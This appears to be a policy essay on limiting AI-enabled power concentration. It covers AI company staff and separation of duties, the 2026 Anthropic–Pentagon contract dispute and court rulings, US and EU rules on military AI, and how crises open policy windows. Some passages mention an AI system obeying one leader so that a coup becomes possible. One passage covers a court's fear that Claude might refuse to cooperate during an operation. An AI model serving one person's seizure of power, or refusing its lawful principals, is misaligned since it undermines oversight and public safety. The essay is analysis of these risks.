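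Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone, just as many banks require two people to approve a large payment. An AI company could apply this to large training runs and to changes in whose orders a model follows. Forethought recommends security controls that hold even against senior executives. Engineers build these controls themselves, so they need less permission to add them than to add the other protections. A chief executive could get around the rule by giving the second approver's job to an AI system that obeys him. To prevent this, the second approver would have to be a named person he can't dismiss, and a copy of each approval would have to go outside the company.

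Staff could also ask for a say in who controls the models. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. Such a seat at an AI company would lose its value if the company dismissed most of the people who vote for it. To prevent this, former employees could keep their votes, or staff could use their influence once to choose an independent body that then appoints its own successors. Either arrangement would need the consent of whoever controls the charter, so staff would have to ask while their departure could still hurt the company.

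### Whether staff would use their power

Many employees may not want to use their bargaining power, because they own shares. NPR's estimate for Anthropic works out at about $44 million per employee, though the real distribution must be very uneven. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires or holders of tens of millions. They have good reason to avoid a fight that would lower the share price. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board, which alone had the legal power to remove the chief executive, reinstated him.

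Wealth can also make it easier for employees to object. An engineer who can sell her shares on the stock market no longer needs her salary, so her company has less power over her than OpenAI had over the people who signed its exit agreements. Coxon has pledged to give his equity away, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A few people like him can raise an alarm, but they can't stop the work if most of their colleagues stay.

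Employees who own shares are likely to be a poor check on a company that is gaining too much power, because they gain along with it. They have more reason to resist a leader who is taking power for himself, since their shares are worth something only while courts protect shareholders, and a ruler who no longer needs staff has no need to pay them. But such a leader is unlikely to announce what he is doing. Employees would instead see something like a request to make a model follow instructions more reliably, or a new security rule that limits who can read the logs, and they would have to recognise the danger while he still needed them.

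## Contract terms before security services depend on an AI supplier

An AI company can effectively refuse an army's demands only while it is hard to replace. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for two purposes. The department cut Anthropic off, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

### Four stages of adoption

An army usually adopts a supplier's AI in stages. It starts with a pilot, in which a few units try the system on routine tasks. If the pilot goes well, the army allows the system onto its classified networks. Staff then build the system into their daily work, and other contractors build products on top of it. The army depends on the supplier once it can't do something important without the system and has no substitute ready.

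| Stage | What the army loses by leaving | What the supplier loses by leaving | Who can set terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few months of testing | A small contract | Either side, since both can leave cheaply |
| Classified access | The time it took to vet the supplier, 18 months in Anthropic's case | The cost of clearances and special models | The supplier, if no rival has clearance |
| Daily work | Months of retraining staff and rebuilding software | More revenue, including sales through other contractors | The army, if several rivals have clearance |
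| Dependence | The ability to carry out some operations | A major customer, and perhaps the government's goodwill | The supplier, unless the government forces it to cooperate |

The number of rival suppliers matters as much as the stage. An army that cannot manage without AI may still be able to drop any one company if it has four interchangeable suppliers.

The best time to ask for limits also differs between suppliers and legislators. A supplier's threat to leave becomes more serious as the army relies more on that supplier, but a legislator who wants to restrict the army should act during the pilot, when the generals have least to lose by accepting a rule.

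### How Claude reached classified networks

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it on 27 August after reviewing the government's files. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

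Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill people without a human decision. Both prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and could not alter the model or switch it off after installation.

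The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while both limits were in force, and its files contain no security objection to them from before March 2026. The department may have found the limits easy to accept because nobody there yet wanted to use Claude for either purpose.

By early 2026 the military was using Claude in real operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, relays Al Jazeera's claim that Claude played a part in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an early March Washington Post report that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. President Trump had ordered every agency to stop using it days earlier.

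### From "all lawful uses" to a deadline

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From early December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under-secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

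On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand general policy. His memo on AI strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. After that, Michael could hardly exempt Anthropic without going against Hegseth's order. Press reports about the talks appeared in January and February, so outsiders had about seven weeks between the memo and the final deadline to influence the result.

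Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to a later statement by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and that no vendor would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

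Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or other agencies. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

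Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses went beyond what the technology could do safely and that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

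### The supply-chain label

American law lets the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems, a power Congress created with hostile foreign firms in mind. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic as such a supplier under two statutes. Two days later, the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later retreated from this claim, since Anthropic has no access to the model once the department has installed it. Michael also complained that Anthropic had been hostile in the press and wanted a say in operational decisions. He later explained that the complaint about operational decisions came from a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's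 leaders had said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the idea of a commander phoning a company during a battle understandably alarmed an official.

The department did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model intended for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. The National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos around the same time, according to press reports in the court record.

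### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each statute has its own route for a challenge. On 26 March Lin, who sits in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called the ruling "a disgrace". The ruling's practical effect was narrow, because under the order the department did not have to use Claude and could still lawfully switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

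On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtained vital AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing two Trump appointees, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on AI's unpredictability, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

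Lin's final ruling on 27 August was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute, which covers sabotage by an adversary. She extended the ruling to eight other agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk.

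On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one, largely because the two laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in Washington covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges thought it reasonable for the department to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Henderson dissented, arguing that this statute also requires malicious intent.

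The evidence for that fear was thin. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The majority also cited Anthropic's doubts about one military operation, although Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government won even after it dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The judges thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates.

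The majority also concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. That conclusion helped the government against the retaliation claim, but it should worry other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the statute against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans.

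Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

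On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted article and so a weaker source. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. According to the court record, the disagreement was narrower, and Anthropic had offered to give up everything except its two limits.

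Other parts of the government can still use Anthropic's models. Around 1 December, the company opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, but Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

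### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of military AI contracts, which it had sued the government to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to exchange information. So the Pentagon had four possible suppliers before it asked any of them to drop their restrictions.

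The files show much less about usage restrictions because the government blacked out much of the text. They include one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, but the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other companies. The comparison below therefore relies partly on press reports and on OpenAI's own account.

| Company | Answer to "all lawful uses" | Limits on military use | What the public can check |
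|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Redacted 2025 contract and extensive court records |
| OpenAI | Accepted, with conditions | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, by its own account | Redacted contracts, including one for classified networks |
| Google | Accepted "any lawful purpose" in April 2026 | No contract text released | Redacted 2025 contract |
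| xAI | Accepted similar terms | No contract text released | Redacted 2025 contract |

OpenAI's limits look very similar to the ones Anthropic lost its contracts for defending, but the wording may set them apart. The excerpt OpenAI published when it announced its deal barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. If the department changed its policy, the limit could disappear without a change to the contract, whereas Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the policy was.

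*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed its three bans in a statement of principles on 8 July, after Altman promised to renegotiate parts of the deal. The statement lists no exception to the ban on directing autonomous weapons, but it is only OpenAI's summary of its contracts.

If the contract contains firm bans, the department gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, and the dispute was probably more about who seemed to be giving the orders than about the two uses. If the bans only repeat existing law and policy, OpenAI gave up almost everything Anthropic was trying to keep. Outsiders need the unredacted text to tell which is true.

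### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The case for the Pentagon is that voters elected the president but not Amodei, and that a company overrides Congress and the courts when it adds its own rules on what the military may do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders can't be sure what the system will do. A brigade that relied on ten AI companies might have to follow ten private codes of conduct. Anyone worried about concentrated power should take this seriously, because a chief executive who could decide when an army may fight would have too much power himself.

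This argument is strong against a supplier that can switch off a system during a war or that expects a phone call before each exception, but much weaker against limits written into a contract in advance. The department could read Anthropic's terms before it signed, and Anthropic had no way to enforce them in the field. Even Lin's ruling confirmed that the department was free to buy from someone else.

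Anthropic told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers. If an analyst needed an hour to study one person's records, studying 250 million adults would take about 125,000 analysts a year. No agency could afford that, so nobody needed a law against it. An AI system could do the same work with a handful of staff, and every step might still be legal.

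Unlike its objection to mass surveillance, Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude was not reliable enough to use in them. That objection will weaken as models improve, while the one to mass surveillance will get stronger. Reliability is also the wrong test for preventing a coup, because a perfectly reliable weapon that obeys one person is more dangerous than a faulty one.

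The best reply to Anthropic is that Congress should close the gap in the law, and OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. But Congress could take years, and until it acts, "all lawful uses" lets the government use AI in ways the old laws failed to foresee. Government lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful, and if a programme is secret, a court may never review their opinion.

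Neither of Anthropic's limits covers whose orders an AI system should follow. A president could build a force that obeys only him without breaching an "all lawful uses" clause until he gave that force an illegal order. Anthropic's limits would still make a power grab harder, because he could not use Claude to track his opponents or to replace reluctant soldiers.

### What early access was worth

Anthropic gained some leverage by getting onto classified networks early. Its two limits stayed in place from 2024 until autumn 2025, and senior officials negotiated with it for three months when they could have switched supplier. Michael still seemed to want a deal after Hegseth announced the designation.

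How quickly agencies dropped Claude is a rough measure of how much they relied on it. The Treasury had removed it within a week of Trump's order, while the military took about seven months, partly during a war. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with Anthropic, a month later than the original 180 days. Replacing Claude was slow enough to make the department reluctant to lose Anthropic, but the department was far from the last stage, at which it would have had no substitute.

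The department could reject Anthropic's limits because other companies could do the work. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors, and OpenAI showed this was true within hours of the deadline. If Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work, the department would have had to accept the limits or try to force the company to drop them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he might have tried to force it.

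The government could also make refusal more expensive than an ordinary customer could, because it could order thousands of other companies to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the agreement itself, which was worth at most $25 million a quarter if spread evenly over two years, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the ban on dealing with military contractors threatened far more. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

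Anthropic survived this and listed successfully in November. A smaller supplier might have given in. Rivals could see both the punishment and the recovery, but when Google accepted "any lawful purpose" in April, the recovery was still far from certain.

Politics may explain the government's response to Anthropic's refusal as much as timing does. Amodei told his staff on 27 February that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. Lin found that Hegseth had wanted to make a public example of the company. Under a different president, the same refusal at the same stage might have led only to a cancelled contract. This is also only one dispute, so it can't show how other governments would behave.

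The best opportunity to protect the two limits was probably July 2025, when the department was signing contracts with all four companies at once. If every contract had contained the same limits, Hegseth could not have threatened to replace one supplier with another. The companies may not have been able to arrange this themselves, since competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing on terms, but Congress or the department could have set the same limits for all of them. Campaigners could not press effectively for a common standard because they could not read the contracts. The Intercept published them 14 months later, when more than half of Anthropic's two-year term had passed and the department had cut the company off.

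A company can regain leverage late if it offers something its rivals can't, as Mythos shows. In May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it. Such a lead may last only until another company catches up, so a supplier that wants to use it to get better terms has to do so quickly.

The next chance for outsiders may come in July 2027. If the other three companies' agreements also run for two years, they will expire then unless the department extends them. Anyone who wants limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons could press for the same wording in every replacement. They should also ask for a way to check compliance, such as an independent inspector with access to classified records. Anthropic's experience shows that a supplier can win a limit and still be unable to see whether the army respects it.

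## Public rules on how governments may use AI

A limit in a supplier's contract lasts only as long as the contract. A law would bind every supplier and the government, but it takes much longer to pass. Most American rules on military AI fall between the two, as orders that a president or a department secretary can sign in an afternoon.

### What it takes to undo a rule

The table below lists places where a ban on using AI to track people for their political views could be written, from the hardest to undo to the easiest.

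| Form of rule | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU treaty | All 27 member states, each of which must also ratify the change | National security is each state's own responsibility |
| EU regulation | The Commission proposes, then Parliament and a large majority of governments agree | The AI Act |
| Act of Congress | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house without him | Human control of nuclear launches |
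| Contract | Both sides can change it, but the government alone can end it | OpenAI's limits on military use |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The 2024 memorandum on AI and national security |
| Department directive | The head of the department | The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons |
| Waiver clause in a directive | One named official | Homeland Security's AI policy |

Contracts rank above memoranda because the government cannot rewrite them by itself. But the US government can normally end its contracts "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.

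The ranking covers only formal removal, but a statute can also include an exception controlled by the person it restrains, as the Atomic Energy Act did when it let the president transfer bombs to the military. Similarly, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security quietly revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The directive still forbids arrests that rely solely on an AI system's output, but the officer could presumably waive that ban too if no law prevented it.

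### The directive on autonomous weapons

Since November 2012, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) has been the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

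The directive has survived under four presidencies, although any secretary could have cancelled it. One reason is that it forbids very little. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the directive when the department updated it in January 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. He said the department updated it because it must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

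In June 2026 President Trump ordered a faster revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and told him to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the department in a letter against shortening tests or reducing human judgement over the use of force, according to his office. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the change is already in force by then and the law gives Congress no veto.

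A yearly review gives critics a regular date to prepare for, which they lacked when the directive could go unchanged for a decade. It also gives every secretary a chance each year to loosen the directive.

The directive shows how an early rule can focus on the wrong thing. Its drafters in 2012 had in mind a machine that fires. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should now count as a weapon system in its own right. If a program proposes 500 targets a day and an officer has a minute to review each, a person still approves every strike, but the program has made most of the choices. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions and keep the basic structure.

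The Pentagon changed its guidance on targeting without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes doctrine approved in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans now initiate those actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, which may be accurate today, since the passage concerns future systems. The change was made in doctrine, so people who followed only Directive 3000.09 would have missed it.

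### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024. A framework issued with it barred defence and intelligence agencies from using AI to suppress free speech or to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also barred them from removing humans from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

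This was probably the closest the United States had come to a public rule against using AI for political repression. It lasted about nineteen months, until Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded Biden's and the guidance that went with it. The Biden administration had written the list when agencies were only starting to use frontier models, and met little resistance. But a president had created the list on his own authority, so a later president could end it the same way.

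The replacement does bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The campaign group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties "lip service". This criticism has some force, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover the legal surveillance that worried Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, asks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He thinks Congress should. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which is usual for such documents.

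The nuclear limit has partly survived because Congress had also written it into law. The defence act of December 2024 made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, but Trump could not rescind it with his memorandum.

### Buying rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to adopt AI faster and to avoid depending on a single supplier. Those instructions exempt national security systems, which the June 2026 memorandum now covers. It requires agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

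Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes this as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. So the main buying rule written since 2025 limits what suppliers may do to the government, and a supplier that asks to restrict the government's own conduct now risks losing government contracts.

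### Congress in 2026

Congress could settle many of these questions, and members have tried. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict the two uses that Anthropic had refused, along with the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. It had not become law by early December. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Members can also hold hearings and send letters, which can embarrass a department but do not bind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after the June memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

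Rules on how the US government may use AI are most likely to pass as part of the defence budget bill, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate committee's version for 2027 would do more to organise autonomous weapons than to restrain them. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, section 917 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and career fields. The House version had no equivalent, and in the autumn it was unclear whether the provision would reach the final act.

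*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have the command running under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027, and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities", according to the memo. Vincent writes that a new command needs a statute, but according to National Law Review, the president can create one himself and tell Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019. That precedent suggests the president can create the command without a statute, though the officer would still need Senate confirmation and the special budget powers may need a law.

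### How Europe left armies and spies out

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already excluded AI used only for military purposes, so campaigners never had a draft that covered it. But this first draft did not exclude national security, so the Act might have at least partly covered intelligence agencies.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company is using it. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, added the national security exclusion to the version they agreed in December 2022. The European Parliament left it out of its version six months later, and civil liberties groups campaigned against it. The governments, with France among the most insistent, kept the exclusion in the final deal, which the two sides reached in December 2023 after a long session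 that also had to settle rules on police facial recognition and general-purpose AI models.

The governments argued that the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state. Critics replied that the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, at least when it requires telephone companies to keep data for it. Parliament did gain something from the word "exclusively", because a system the police also use still falls under the Act, which restricts live facial recognition in public places.

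The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted an AI convention in May 2024. The convention doesn't cover armies, because the organisation's 1949 statute puts national defence outside its remit. It also lets governments exempt their agencies' national security work, though that work must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The United States, which took part as an observer, was among the governments that wanted a wide exemption. Campaign groups objected, but they had been shut out of the meetings where governments drafted the convention.

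Both exclusions could in theory be changed. The Commission must report by August 2029 on how the Act is working and could then propose an amendment, but passing it would require votes from many of the governments that asked for the exclusion. Amending the convention would require every party's acceptance.

The opportunity to set rules for armies had therefore passed before drafting began. For intelligence agencies it lasted about 32 months, and campaigners had most of the advantages that acting early is supposed to bring: an unfinished text, an ally with a formal vote, and agencies that did not yet rely heavily on AI. They still lost, because the governments whose consent was needed wanted to remain free to use the technology later.

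### The rules Forethought proposed

In 2025, Forethought recommended that governments adopt several rules specifically to prevent coups. The June 2026 memorandum includes rules similar to some of these, mostly for other reasons.

| Proposed rule | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | American national security AI must operate in line with law, policy and guidance | What a system should do if a leader's order breaks the law |
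| Military AI comes from several suppliers | American agencies must bring in models from several suppliers | Any protection for a supplier that refuses |
| No single person directs enough military AI for a coup | None known in any country | The whole rule |
| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | No censorship or ideological bias in American national security AI | An independent judge of what is partisan |
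| Technical limits enforce a supplier's terms | None; American agencies must prevent suppliers from disabling systems | The whole rule |

The requirement for several suppliers does little to protect the public from a president, although it does protect the army from any one company. If agencies drop every company that insists on limits, the remaining suppliers will all offer much the same terms. The memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards "a given set of objectives", without limiting whose objectives they may be.

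The ban on disabling systems conflicts with Forethought's proposal, though the Pentagon has reason to fear a supplier that can shut its systems off. One compromise would be to build the limits into the system with the government's agreement, so that neither side could change them alone.

The rule against one-person control is the most important for preventing a coup, and it is the one governments are furthest from adopting. The plan for a single drone command would not necessarily break the rule, since much depends on who could order the drones into action at home, but it moves in the wrong direction and has a fixed date.

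### Before reliance, or after abuse

Some argue that rules pass most easily before agencies rely on a system. Others argue that agencies accept limits only after someone has exposed an abuse, and they can point to American surveillance law, where reform mostly followed scandals.

Governments seem to accept early limits on their own use of AI when officials don't expect to want what the rule forbids. The Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and Congress wrote the principle of human control over nuclear weapons into law, without any scandal and before the technology was in wide use. European governments refused limits at an equally early stage. Few generals want a computer to start a nuclear war, but intelligence agencies could easily imagine wanting AI to analyse data on a whole population. Acting early makes a rule easier to accept, but it probably can't overcome a clear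 wish to keep an option open.

Waiting for abuse before reforming the rules is particularly weak here because somebody has to see the abuse first. The 2026 targeting doctrine is not public, and Trump's memorandum provides for a classified annex. Reform would also come too late after a seizure of power.

The remaining option is rules that officials can accept now and that would matter more later. Congress could, for instance, require military AI to refuse any order a soldier would have a duty to refuse. Trump's memorandum promises to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command" and defines that chain by its "lawful objective", so the administration would find it awkward to oppose such a law. In exchange, Congress could offer the budget powers that the Pentagon wants for its new drone command, which only Congress may be able to grant. The Pentagon will need those powers less if the command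 is already working well under delegated authority by October 2027.

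## What crises make possible, and for whom

American surveillance law has mostly changed after a scandal or an attack, so some people who worry about AI hope an accident will give them a similar chance. Crises push governments to act, but governments tend to act on whatever proposal is already available.

### How a policy window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of this in 1984. He saw problems, proposals and politics as three streams that run more or less separately through a government. Officials notice a problem because of a disaster, a bad statistic or a flood of complaints. Specialists work on proposals for years, sometimes before the problem those proposals would solve has arisen. Elections, interest groups and the public mood determine what politicians will vote for. A policy window is a chance, usually brief, to join the three streams. *Multiple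 Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest a lot of time and energy in getting one change adopted, do most of the joining.

Suppose a lawyer has drafted a bill under which two officials must approve any use of armed drones inside the country. For eight years nobody wants it. Then police drones injure a crowd of protesters, and a party that campaigned against police violence wins the next election. Legislators want something to vote for, and she can give them her bill the next morning. A rival who starts drafting that day needs months to check the text against existing law and negotiate with the police, and by then the legislators may have lost interest. Critics have also had eight years to find flaws in her bill, so it's harder to attack than a new one.

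A proposal adopted after a crisis doesn't have to fit the problem closely. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) traces Kingdon's framework to a 1972 model in which people in organisations carry solutions around, looking for problems to attach them to. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months later, largely by finishing bills it already had.

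With Kingdon's framework, it is easy to look back at a law that passed and find a problem, a proposal and willing politicians, but much harder to predict which disaster will produce a law. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that researchers apply the framework loosely and define its terms in different ways.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw attention to a public problem. He found that they don't automatically open windows for policy change. According to Signé, the result depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to mobilise. For example, a community of seismologists and engineers had earthquake proposals to promote, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby.

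AI-enabled power concentration does badly on all of these counts. The public hardly knows the term, the harm may be invisible until late, and only a few dozen people work on it, while AI companies and defence contractors employ large lobbying staffs. Signé also cites research by Schiff (2024), which found that public attention to AI on social media moved Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics.

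A focusing event can also take attention away from other dangers. Birkland and a co-author studied the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. According to the summary of their work in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, the turn to "homeland security" after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had weakened the government's ability to manage natural disasters.

### Three shocks in American surveillance law

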